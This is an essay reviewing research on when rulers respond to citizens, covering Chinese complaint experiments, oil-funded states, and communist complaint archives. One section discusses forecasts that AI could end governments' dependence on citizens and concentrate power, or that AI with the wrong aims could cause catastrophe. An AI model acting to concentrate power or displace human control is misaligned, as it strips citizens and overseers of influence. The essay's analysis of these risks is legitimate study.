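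Jinwen Wu later reran the analysis on the original data, supervised by one of the original researchers, and obtained the same main estimates. This confirms the calculations but isn't a new experiment.

The experiment measured only written replies. The man and his family were fictitious, so the researchers could not observe whether a threat would have got them the money. About a fifth of the counties that replied to the plain request did not explain how to get the benefit or whom to ask, often saying that the letter lacked details such as an address. A threat might be less effective at getting an official to overrule a neighbourhood committee than at getting the same official to write back.

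### Letters with little prospect of trouble

Nearly a third of counties replied to a man who made no threats. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, found a higher rate in prefectures, one level above counties, where mayors' offices sent helpful answers to 43 percent of letters. Between July 2012 and August 2013, they sent 1,225 letters to online mailboxes that invite citizens to write to the mayor. An unemployed person asked about poverty relief, a migrant worker about the minimum wage, a recent graduate about starting a business, and an entrepreneur about business taxes.

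That is well within the range researchers have found in democracies. In similar studies, American state legislators answered between 19 and 57 percent of messages, depending on the subject, and Italian local officials answered 33 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the mayors, because a Chinese prefecture has nearly four million residents on average and a large bureaucracy, while an American state legislator has a small staff. But it shows that officials who face no voters can be about as willing to answer a simple question as officials who do.

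The officials seem not to have sorted the letters by how dangerous or important the writer was. They gave helpful answers to 46 percent of the migrant workers and 45 percent of the graduates. They also answered entrepreneurs asking about tax rules, who were unlikely to start a riot. Distelhorst and Hou therefore proposed that officials answer harmless letters to keep people writing.

The argument starts with a citizen deciding whether a letter is worth the effort. Suppose a useful answer would be worth 100 yuan to her and writing takes effort she values at 20. She writes as long as she thinks the chance of a useful answer is at least one in five. If the office ignores her, she lowers her estimate, and after a few disappointments she stops writing. The government then no longer learns from her about problems such as a failing agency or a dispute that might turn violent. Where many people have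 reason to write, the government loses more information by providing a poor service, so it has more reason to provide a good one.

If this is right, citizens have modest leverage even when they threaten nobody, because they can withhold information the government wants. That leverage lasts only while the government wants the information and has no easier way to get it. Citizens could not have used it against the regulators in the pollution experiment, who would have had the same meter readings if everyone had stopped writing. But a government can't meter everything, and it may also want to know what people think of its policies.

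Distelhorst and Hou support their theory by comparing prefectures. Mayors' offices gave more helpful answers where farming made up less of the economy, and the researchers argue that people there deal with more government agencies and so have more to ask. Answers were also more helpful where there had been more labour protests. Local government revenue made no difference to how helpful the answers were once these factors were taken into account.

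Distelhorst and Hou acknowledge another possible explanation for the link with protests. Officials in a restless prefecture may become nervous about everyone and answer even harmless letters more carefully. They point out that this would not explain why less agricultural prefectures also did better. Protests and industries were not randomly assigned to prefectures, so an unmeasured difference between places could also explain both patterns.

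Distelhorst and Hou also read 100 real letters that ten prefectures had published on their websites. About three quarters were about public services, such as cold radiators, unpaved roads and missing benefits, and 17 percent asked officials to intervene in an economic dispute. Only 4 percent reported corruption, though the offices had probably filtered out the most embarrassing letters before publication. One writer who accused officials of misconduct promised to keep reporting it to higher levels "all the way to Beijing" if nothing happened.

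### Reports and ratings from outside the government

Officials may also respond to organizations that monitor them regularly. *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action* (Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt 2021) reports a randomized trial on polluted urban waterways, run with an organization whose volunteers monitored water quality and sent their findings to local and provincial authorities. Pollution decreased, but posters that gave the information to the public had no detectable effect.

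Two differences may explain why this result seems to contradict the Weibo experiment, in which publicity was much more effective than private complaint. First, the volunteers' findings may have been new to the authorities, since an urban stream need not have an official meter reporting every hour. Second, a poster beside a stream informs residents without showing officials that any of them are angry, whereas a Weibo post that tags the regulator informs the public and shows officials that someone is angry. Because the findings may have been new, the trial is better evidence than the Weibo experiment that officials act on information they didn't already have. It doesn't show that information alone was enough, because the findings also went to the provincial government, which is above the local one.

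In *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of publicly rating city governments in China. The central government requires cities to disclose how they manage pollution, but many do so incompletely. When a non-governmental organization publicly rated randomly selected cities on their compliance, those cities disclosed more within a year, and the improvement continued into a second year.

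The ratings may have worked because city officials cared about their reputation, or about what the central government would think of a city that was publicly failing to follow its orders. The organization couldn't punish anyone, but it could help the central government notice who deserved punishment. The ratings don't appear to have worked by stirring up the public, since they did not increase dissatisfaction about pollution, according to China Development Brief's *Study finds that monitoring of local governments by NGOs improves compliance*.

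### How much threat a private complaint carries

In all of these experiments, the officials still had superiors who could learn of the complaints. Every level of government can see complaints made through the environment ministry's hotline and website, so a private appeal made there is hidden from the public but not from the people who decide promotions. Fewer than 5 percent of county forums displayed a new post before staff had reviewed it, so hardly anyone outside the government would have seen the request for Dibao when it arrived. But county leaders typically receive regular summaries of complaints, and their governments evaluate the offices that handle requests on speed and thoroughness.

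A clerk could therefore have a reason to answer even the politest letter, because ignoring it might count against the office, and someone the county ignores might later join a crowd. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a citizen with leverage doesn't have to mention it. If the same is true here, the plain requests and private appeals were backed voice with an unspoken threat.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with that view. A direct message on Weibo, which superiors would not normally see, reduced violations about as much as an appeal through the ministry's website or hotline. Phoning the plant also worked about as well, although its manager may have feared that the caller would contact the regulator next. The differences between these channels were too uncertain to rule out that the ones superiors could monitor worked moderately better.

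In the county experiment, which gives a better indication, adding an explicit threat raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, so officials must have seen less threat in the plain request. The plain request drew replies from 32 percent of counties and the hint of collective action from 42 percent, so about three quarters of the replies to the hint would probably have come without it. Some of those replies may still have depended on the evaluations and weekly summaries, but the experiment did not measure how many.

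The pollution experiment suggests the opposite. Private complaints achieved less than two fifths of what the same complaints achieved in public. The regulators knew the facts in both cases, so this is roughly how officials might behave when they learn nothing new from complaints and their careers depend on keeping people calm. The private complaints still had some effect, possibly because some regulators were embarrassed or felt they should do their job when somebody asked. Dictators in the laboratory also gave more to people who asked, even though the request contained no new information.

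A complaint can also carry a threat for a clerk but not for the leadership. For a clerk whose superior can read the complaint and may punish neglect, it is backed voice. For the leadership, it may be only information about which clerks are neglecting their work. The leadership creates the clerk's fear by grading officials on how they handle complaints, and can remove it by ending the grading.

Whether officials would keep answering private complaints after citizens lose their leverage therefore depends on why the leadership wants them answered. If it only wants to prevent unrest, it could stop caring about unanswered letters once unrest could no longer hurt it. If it also wants cleaner air, or wants poverty relief to reach the poor, it would still find it useful for citizens to report local officials who fail to deliver these things. China's leadership plausibly had both motives when these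 experiments took place. It had declared a "war on pollution" in 2014, after years of protests over pollution across the country.

The complaints in these experiments also asked for things the leadership had already approved. The volunteers wanted regulators to enforce national standards, the unemployed man wanted a benefit from a national programme, and the city ratings measured obedience to central rules. Such complaints can correct local officials who depart from the leadership's wishes. A citizen who thinks the leadership's own policy is mistaken has no higher office to write to, and none of these experiments tested what would happen to a complaint about that policy.

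## States that do not need their citizens' taxes, and the forecast that AI will create more

China's leadership, which made the rules those officials followed, still depends on what its people produce. Some governments depend on their people much less because they earn most of their money by selling oil abroad. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on income from a resource rather than on taxes. If rulers listen to citizens partly because they need tax revenue, citizens of rentier states should have less influence.

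### Oil and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested this with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross compared each government's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with the country's fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the state had been before. Relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of the economy, lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Farm exports did not, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and most of its earnings go to private owners.

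Oil could have this effect in several ways. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so that they demand less of it. It can also buy support or hire more police. In Ross's data, governments that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic. Once Ross took taxes into account, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. By this rough test, light taxation explains only a small part of oil's effect.

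The larger difficulty is that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. When Ross allowed for the Arabian Peninsula being less democratic for reasons of its own, the effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. A stricter test compares each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of any lasting difference in culture or history. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect in that test.

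In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied the stricter test to data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil or minerals held back democracy. They also found that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the long period had hidden the effect. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil a year per inhabitant, and in 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then took over the industry, with nationalizations peaking between 1973 and 1976.

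Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted a country as a producer only if it had at least $500 of oil income per person, the rate elsewhere was five times as high. They also found the effect after 1980 when they compared each country with itself. Andersen and Ross pointed out that the progress of the 53 states means little because countries without oil progressed much further.

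The timing supports the idea that revenue matters. Oil made little difference while foreign companies kept the profits, and seems to have started protecting dictators once their governments received the money. But among other changes in the same years, oil became far more expensive, which may have given foreign powers more reason to protect friendly rulers in oil-producing countries. Comparing each country with itself over time doesn't rule out this kind of explanation, because such a change would have affected oil states more than others.

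Later reviews disagree about how general the effect is. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross also reports that since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic. Oil companies tend to avoid unstable dictatorships, so bad government should reduce oil production. This counts against another explanation Ross considered, that bad government makes countries depend on oil. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that results differ widely between regions and that substantial evidence contradicts a general effect. The strongest evidence is that oil helps existing dictators stay in power. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*,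 accept this but see no consensus on the wider claim. It is much less clear whether oil also undermines democracies.

ExxonMobil found vast offshore oil deposits in Guyana in 2015. The government lost a vote of no confidence in 2018, delayed the election that should have followed for over a year, and then took five months to concede defeat. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, argue that oil was not to blame. Guyana's parties had fought over elections along ethnic lines for decades, the winner takes nearly all the power, and the crisis began before much oil money had arrived. Oil now provides over 37 percent of government revenue, but it has done so for too short a time to show how it will affect Guyana's politics.

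None of this research directly measures whether rulers respond to complaints. A democracy score reflects how a country chooses and restrains its rulers, but an unelected ruler might still repair a water supply when people complain. Oil money also tends to both reduce a government's need for taxes and increase its ability to pay police. Comparing countries therefore can't easily show whether citizens lose influence because their ruler no longer needs their taxes or because the ruler can afford to suppress them.

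### Taxes, revolts and the demand for a say

A government can choose at random whom to tax, which allows an experiment that would be impossible with oil wealth. In 2016, the provincial government of Kasaï Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods among the 356 in the city of Kananga, where most people had never been asked to pay a formal tax. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* examined whether people in the taxed neighbourhoods then tried harder to influence the government. National elections had been postponed indefinitely, so Weigel worked with the province to create other ways for people to take part, a World Bank blog post explains. They could attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government's performance.

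The campaign raised the share of owners who paid property tax from 0.1 to 11.6 percent and increased participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent. Taking part cost the average citizen about as much as a household earned in a day. People in the taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater responsibility to provide services.

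A government that stops taxing may therefore hear less from its citizens and have less reason to listen. But the experiment measured whether people spoke up, not whether the government responded. The extra participation may not have come from taxpayers using their leverage, since most people in the taxed neighbourhoods still didn't pay. They may have learned that the government had money worth asking for, which a well-publicized oil boom might also teach them. According to a summary from ICTD, a research centre on taxation, the study covers people's first experience of being taxed, so the effect may fade as they get used to it. Three quarters of those who came to the meetings were men.

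Taxes can also provoke people to revolt rather than ask for representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxation in the Middle East had caused uprisings, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson argued that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. This is hard to test within a single country, because a government's plans for reform may affect the amount of unrest. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. An uprising in Paris might frighten ministers in Brussels, but Belgian voting law is unlikely to have caused it. Using two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, Aidt and Jensen found robust evidence consistent with the theory, and some evidence that war also led to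 reform. An earlier version of *Workers of the World, Unite!* reported little support for the rival theory that modernization led elites to extend the vote.

Their measure separates the threat of revolution from a country's own politics, but not entirely from the effect of persuasion. News of a revolution abroad frightens a government, but it also spreads the revolutionaries' arguments and may encourage reformers already in parliament. Some ministers in Brussels, for example, might have changed their minds about who deserved a vote.

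### The same money in different hands

Norway is the usual example of handling oil well. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. Masi and Ricciuti, in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that experienced oil shocks with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. In most of the 12, democracy suffered in the long run, but not in those where it had already been strong.

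However, Norway doesn't show what happens when a government can do without its people. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which discusses how AI may change what governments want from their citizens, puts oil's share of state revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway's government still has to get most of its money from elsewhere, much of it from ordinary taxpayers. Its institutions have controlled a large windfall, but only while taxpayers had leverage.

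*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that comes closer to holding income constant. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Sultan Qaboos of Oman expanded public services rapidly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 per thousand in 1971 to 109 in 2010.

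Rulers with similar incomes can therefore treat their people very differently. One explanation is that Qaboos cared more about his subjects than Obiang did. Eibl and Hertog emphasize that both rulers wanted to survive, and that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. They think this explains the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman's. If they are right, Omanis got clinics because the sultan still had reason to fear them, even though he didn't need their taxes. He may have felt both fear and concern, and two countries are too few to tell which mattered more.

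### The forecast that AI will end rulers' dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their people partly because people vote and partly because governments can't function without them. They suspect the second reason matters more, though it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been able to do without people. AI could remove this dependence without any machine trying to seize power. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper than officials, because rival countries were using it, and because machines under their control would not take bribes or challenge their authority.

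*The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments and companies invest in people because people produce taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that own the AI, and would have no financial reason to educate anybody. Even if parents still preferred human teachers for their children, that wouldn't give the government a reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from, and would take it as a warning if AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

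Governments could not make up the difference by raising taxes on the remaining workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, and ε describes how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. Suppose ε is 0.5. If capital receives 40 percent of income, labour taxes can raise at most about 46 percent of the economy's output. If capital's share rises to 80 percent, the limit falls to 18 percent, and at 95 percent it is about 5 percent. The government would then lose very little revenue if workers stopped paying taxes.

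Rulers would probably stop needing some citizens before others. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace people in office work first, and in manual work later, as robots improve. Surveillance is also largely office work, so a government might be able to do without informers and analysts long before it could do without police and soldiers, who might be among the last people it needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government with AI surveillance to detect unrest and stop it before it grows. They also expect AI to help draft and interpret laws, which could become too complicated for people to use against the state without AI's help.

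Losing their jobs to AI would not by itself leave citizens without leverage. As long as the police and soldiers are human, they can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, and they may be more likely to do so if their own parents are unemployed.

Keeping an army loyal costs less than keeping a whole country content, and oil money has helped rulers pay for that loyalty. Soldiers who are well paid and live apart from everyone else may use their leverage over the ruler only for themselves. If robots replaced these soldiers, citizens would lose even the chance of the army taking their side.

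A government might for a time no longer need most people's work but still fear revolt. Citizens might then win generous payments, as Omanis won public services. Drago and Laine doubt that these would last, because the government could withdraw them once surveillance and armed drones had made revolt hopeless. Acemoglu and Robinson described the same commitment problem, except that here the threat of revolt would not return. Kulveit and colleagues add that such payments would reverse the old relationship between taxpayers and the state, because a government that once depended on people's taxes could threaten to cut off their income.

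### How far AI would resemble oil

Writers on AI sometimes make rentier states sound worse than they are. Irwin and colleagues say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality. Comparing AI to oil can also understate the danger AI might pose. Even the richest oil state needs people to guard its palaces, so Oman's example shows only how rulers behave when they don't need taxes but still need soldiers. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. Drago and Laine see no such limit for AI and therefore expect its effects to be worse.

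Citizens would also have more leverage as consumers than they do in an oil state. An oil state sells to foreigners, so it can keep its own people poor without losing customers, but an AI company that sells mainly to people at home needs them to have money. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so a government that let most households become poor would damage the businesses it taxed. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich individuals could eventually trade mostly among themselves, buying land, energy, computer chips and robots. That may be possible, but today's economy is far from that.

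People's spending gives them little leverage if the money comes from the government. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models that governments would collect where people use the service. Suppose the tax is 10 percent, and a household spends $100 of its state allowance on AI services before tax. The government gets only $10 back, so it would save far more than it lost by ending the allowance, unless the household's spending supported something else the government needed.

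AI profits are also easier to move than oil fields. Irwin and colleagues expect AI companies to move their digital assets to low-tax countries, as other technology companies have done, leaving governments short of money just as unemployment rises. Such a government would resemble an oil state before the nationalizations of the 1970s. Foreign companies kept the profits then, and Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil in that period. The government would still need its citizens' taxes, although citizens without work might have little to pay. Power over citizens might then pass to the companies, which voters can't remove.

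Growth from AI is uncertain. *The political-economic risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but severe outcome in which AI concentrates the economy so much that democratic institutions break down and human productivity collapses. Carvalho argues that without measures to prevent this, the expected surge in growth might never happen. The ruler would then be closer to running a failing state than a rich one.

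### Who would be left in charge

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that governments may stop serving citizens whose work has no economic value, but doubts that everybody would lose power. Although wages would disappear, some people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax these heavily and give the money to people. If AI worked as its makers intended, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. These leaders would be few enough to agree on how to stop the loss.

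Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group, and guesses that either this or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims is about ten times as likely as a general loss of power under well-behaved AI. Davidson calls this a rough judgement, but it identifies a real gap in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. They explain why a government might stop needing its citizens more convincingly than they explain why the people running the government would lose control of it.

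The dispute is about who would rule citizens without leverage, not whether they would regain any influence, but the answer could still matter a great deal to them. A human elite might keep some of the sympathy that players show in laboratory dictator games, and might have relatives among the people it governed. Davidson thinks that AI systems with good aims could govern better than selfish or incompetent humans, so handing decisions to them might be right. People would then depend on the systems' aims and on how the systems responded to objections.

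Davidson also argues that society could deal with a gradual loss of power as it happened, helped by AI and a better understanding of the problem. If everybody were losing power, they would all want to stop it. But Davidson thinks it more likely that the people best placed to act would be gaining power at everyone else's expense. Citizens might notice what was happening but no longer have any way to make their rulers respond. For a similar reason, Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce taxes such as the token tax before those governments lose the incentive to help their citizens.

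### How much leverage work still provides

Human work is still too valuable for any large economy to do without. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the American economy at around 60 percent, where it had stayed for more than a century.

Irwin and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will cause mass unemployment. They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that job prospects worsened for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not for experienced workers. Young people trying to enter these occupations may already have less bargaining power, but a general strike would still bring the United States to a halt.

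Labour's share of income is only a rough guide to leverage, because it measures what workers are paid rather than what would be lost if they stopped working. A few electricians who keep a data centre running might earn a tiny part of its revenue and still be able to shut it down. Well-paid programmers have little leverage if their employer can replace them with software next week. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers in such an economy would be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their leverage.

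## Records of complaint and flight under communist rule

Government files sometimes show what a ruler does with a complaint, which democracy scores and tax receipts can't. Communist governments invited citizens to write to them, counted the letters and sent their leaders regular summaries. Since 1989, historians have been able to read many of these papers. The leaders still needed their people's labour, so the population as a whole had leverage, but a pensioner who wrote in about a leaking roof had almost none.

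### How a feared government learns what people think

When a ruler punishes critics, people stop criticizing, and the ruler loses track of how unhappy they are. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma, and they usually predict that such a ruler will repress too much, concede too little and eventually fall to a surprise revolt. Yet communist one-party states lasted a long time. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov calculates in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (2013) that by 2000 they had survived for 46 years on average, compared with 29 for other one-party states. Dimitrov, who grew up in Bulgaria and later worked in its party and secret police archives, thinks these governments lasted partly because they found ways to learn what people wanted.

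Opinion polls weren't much help while people were afraid. CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023) mentions a Bulgarian researcher whose polls showed 90 to 92 percent agreement with official policy. The researcher's office told the leadership that this couldn't be true, which the leadership already knew. Informants' reports could also mislead, because people who suspect that someone is listening may pretend to be loyal. The secret police also collected jokes and rumours, and in one Bulgarian report even dreams, but they didn't know what to do with them, since a joke about the leader might come from an enemy of the state or from someone who simply liked jokes.

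Letters of complaint were more useful, as Dimitrov explained in an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023). People who wanted a flat, a job or an unpaid pension had to say what they lacked, so they had no reason to pretend to be content. Dimitrov also says that they didn't lie, which is hard to believe of all of them, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate, as in models of cheap talk. But if people exaggerate about as much every year, a rise in letters about housing still suggests that housing is getting worse. Party officials were more interested in such trends than in any single letter.

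### Bulgaria's complaint reports

In 1970 the Central Committee of Bulgaria's Communist Party set up an Information-Sociological Center to follow public opinion through complaints, rumours and jokes. It produced weekly, monthly and yearly reports in at most 160 copies, for Politburo members, ministers, provincial leaders and chief editors. Some reports existed in a single copy for the leader. *What the Party Wanted to Know* (Dimitrov 2014) recounts that scholars thought the files were lost until routine repairs at the Central State Archive in Sofia uncovered about 2,000 of them in a closet.

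One Bulgarian adult in ten wrote a complaint in 1984. About 14 percent of the complaints concerned housing, 13 percent land and building disputes, and 14 percent bad treatment by officials, including corruption. In most cases a local office had already refused the writer something. The writer almost always wrote to an authority one or two levels above that office, which could order it to reconsider its decision. Dimitrov calls this proxy accountability, because the higher authority overrules or punishes the local official on the citizen's behalf.

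Local officials would have liked fewer complaints, since most were about something the officials had done or failed to do, but national leaders wanted more because they used the letters to learn what was happening in places they couldn't watch. Citizens who complained had to trust that the leaders would side with them before local officials could retaliate.

People who complained could face severe revenge. *Whistleblower or Troublemaker?* (Harrison 2008) describes the case of Nikolaenko, a disabled pensioner in Soviet Uzbekistan who wrote to newspapers in the 1950s about abuses on the local collective farm. The farm's managers had workers plough up his orchard and vegetable plot. The local secret police collected statements that he had threatened to kill people, and the prosecutor charged him with planning to murder several officials. After a court threw the case out twice, the prosecutor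 sent him to a psychiatric clinic in Tashkent, where the doctors found him sane and released him. By then his family had lost his pension and fled the district. He appealed to Moscow, which sent an investigator in 1959 and took his side.

Harrison also reports Nicholas Lampert's study of 70 cases in the Soviet national press between 1979 and 1983. Of the 80 people accused of wrongdoing, 64 suffered some penalty, but so did 39 of the 66 people who complained. Newspapers chose which cases to print, so ordinary letters probably achieved much less. In 1975 the party's Central Committee and the three biggest Moscow dailies together received more than 7,000 letters on an average working day, and Harrison concludes that nearly all went unanswered.

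A few letters reached the top leaders. In 1981 the secretariat of the Soviet Central Committee discussed a shortage of table salt after complaints that shoppers stampeded whenever salt appeared and that small children were going from door to door begging for a pinch. In 1987 a peasant in Henan province wrote to China's premier, Zhao Ziyang, who called a special meeting about shortages of fertilizer and diesel. Both governments took emergency measures. The peasant couldn't have threatened Zhao, but communist leaders knew that shortages could lead to unrest. In Poland, riots over meat had grown into protests that destabilized the whole system.

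### Fewer letters and more protests

Bulgaria's leaders tried to make complaining worthwhile. The Politburo ordered officials to handle letters better in 1977, and a law on complaints followed in 1980. The share of complaints decided in the writer's favour rose from 20 to 30 percent in the mid-1970s to as much as 45 percent in the early 1980s, when about half of corruption complaints led to a punishment. By 1988, after the economy had faltered, only 14.5 percent of complaints succeeded, and people were sending half as many as in 1984. If the success rate was still near 45 percent in 1984, the number of successful complaints fell by about five sixths in four years.

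Distelhorst and Hou argued that people who expect no answer stop writing. Complaints can therefore fall even when the shops are empty and the electricity keeps failing. If the number of people with a problem doubles while the share who write falls from 40 percent to 10, the number of letters halves.

Todor Zhivkov, who ruled Bulgaria for 35 years, seems to have understood that when people stop complaining, they may be satisfied or may have lost faith in the government. In 1989 he told his chief of staff about a provincial leader who had set aside a day to receive the public, and nobody came. The leader told an aide that either officials had solved everyone's problems or people no longer believed in them. Zhivkov had other reports that could show which was true, including polls in which people said their lives were getting worse and summaries of public anger about corruption.

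Chinese leaders interpreted the number of complaints in the same way. Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's current leader, said that more complaints meant more people trusted the party. Complaints to China's provincial offices fell between 1984 and 1989, while inflation reached double digits and city workers began to fear for their jobs. In the spring of 1989, workers joined the students protesting in Beijing. Dimitrov concludes that complaints and protests are substitutes, so people who stop complaining protest instead.

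The evidence that unresponsive governments receive fewer complaints is weaker for China than for Bulgaria. No national figures show how many Chinese complaints succeeded before 1989. Dimitrov infers that the government had become less responsive from the fall in complaints, so that fall can't also confirm the pattern. His later figures don't always fit it. Between 1997 and 2004, complaints rose from 5.5 million to 13.7 million a year, while protests and riots, which officials call mass incidents, rose from 15,000 to 74,000. Mass layoffs had given people a reason to complain and to protest. After that, complaints declined and mass incidents kept increasing, as Dimitrov would predict.

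By Dimitrov's account, Zhivkov's government fell even though it knew in detail how unpopular it was. It no longer had the money to give people what they asked for, and people were no longer afraid enough for repression to work. The government's own reports may even have hastened its end. Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of Dimitrov's later book, notes that the colleagues who removed Zhivkov in November 1989 dared to act only after reading security service reports of growing discontent.

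Most models of voice assume that a ruler who wants to correct a mistake can do so. Bulgaria's leaders had good information and, because they wanted to survive, a strong reason to use it, but they still couldn't fill the shops.

### Peng Dehuai's letter to Mao

The Chinese leadership had made a much worse mistake thirty years earlier, when it was better placed to correct its course. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country in a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes with shared canteens, and about 90 million people went to work smelting steel, many of them at small home-made furnaces. Local leaders wildly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on the reported figures. People in the countryside were already starving when the party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan in July 1959.

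Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a personal letter to Mao dated 14 July 1959. Peng (1959) began with the campaign's achievements, then wrote that the steel drive had brought losses as well as gains, that officials had exaggerated their results, and that "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" had carried people away. He asked Mao to excuse him as a simple man without subtlety. Mao circulated the letter among the party's leaders and answered it in front of them on 23 July.

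In *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) called the steel drive a "great catastrophe", said that the main responsibility was his, and admitted that he understood nothing about industrial planning. Nobody had worked out how much coal and iron the campaign would need or how the railways would carry it. He told officials to listen to criticism even when it hurt, and said he had learned to do so for a week or two at a time before counter-attacking.

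He counter-attacked by questioning the critics' loyalty. He noted that they had put "loss" before "gain" and took the order to be deliberate. He said they were "still thirty kilometres away from the rightists", which was uncomfortably close in a party that had purged its rightists two years before. He warned that the state would collapse if the newspapers printed one error from each of the country's 700,000 production brigades. He also said that if the army wouldn't follow him, he would find another one, which must have sounded pointed because he was in a dispute with the minister who ran the army.

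Peng lost his post. In September he wrote to thank Mao for his "patience in educating" him, and the letter is appended to a note by Mao (1959) in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. By then, mentioning a shortage could be used as evidence against a person. Two days after that note, Mao mocked people who seized on a lack of pork, soap or umbrellas to say that the party had done badly (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*).

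Mao knew much of what had gone wrong, but he seems to have thought the worst was over. At Lushan he described the trouble as a few tense months around the Spring Festival, with too few vegetables and hair-grips. A candid report on the villages could have corrected him, but he treated criticism mainly as information about the critic, so more criticism would have persuaded him that he had more enemies. After Peng's fall, few officials would have been willing to write such a report.

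Liu Shaoqi, then head of state, explained the leadership's reasoning to a conference of 7,000 officials in January 1962. In the speech, translated in *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990), Liu said that quite a few of the specific points in Peng's letter were "factually correct". He added that a Politburo member did nothing wrong by writing to the chairman, and that the letter's accuracy was "not the issue". Peng's offence, according to Liu, was that he had led a clique, had foreign connections and meant to take over the party. Liu said that others who had said the same things about steel and canteens had been within their rights because they hadn't organized, and Mao interrupted to agree.

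The text comes from a Red Guard pamphlet, and the official edition of Liu's works omits the passage. Schoenhals and Stone doubt the charges against Peng, and think Liu wanted to keep Mao's support while protecting other critics. Even so, Liu was telling a hall full of officials that the party had punished a man for a letter that was largely true. Peng's position may have made things worse for him, because a marshal could reach Mao but also looked like a rival. A peasant who wrote the same letter could not have frightened Mao, but probably could not have reached him either.

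In Time's *No Dissent*, a participant in the Lushan meeting recalls expecting it to moderate the party's policies and says the party instead moved further left. The famine lasted until 1961. *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?* (Torigian 2026) puts the famine's death toll at as many as 30 million, and other estimates range from about 16 million to 45 million.

Meng, Qian and Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and that more people died in the regions that produced more food per person. They argue that this happened because the state set grain quotas by the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive regions, and couldn't adjust when the harvest fell short.

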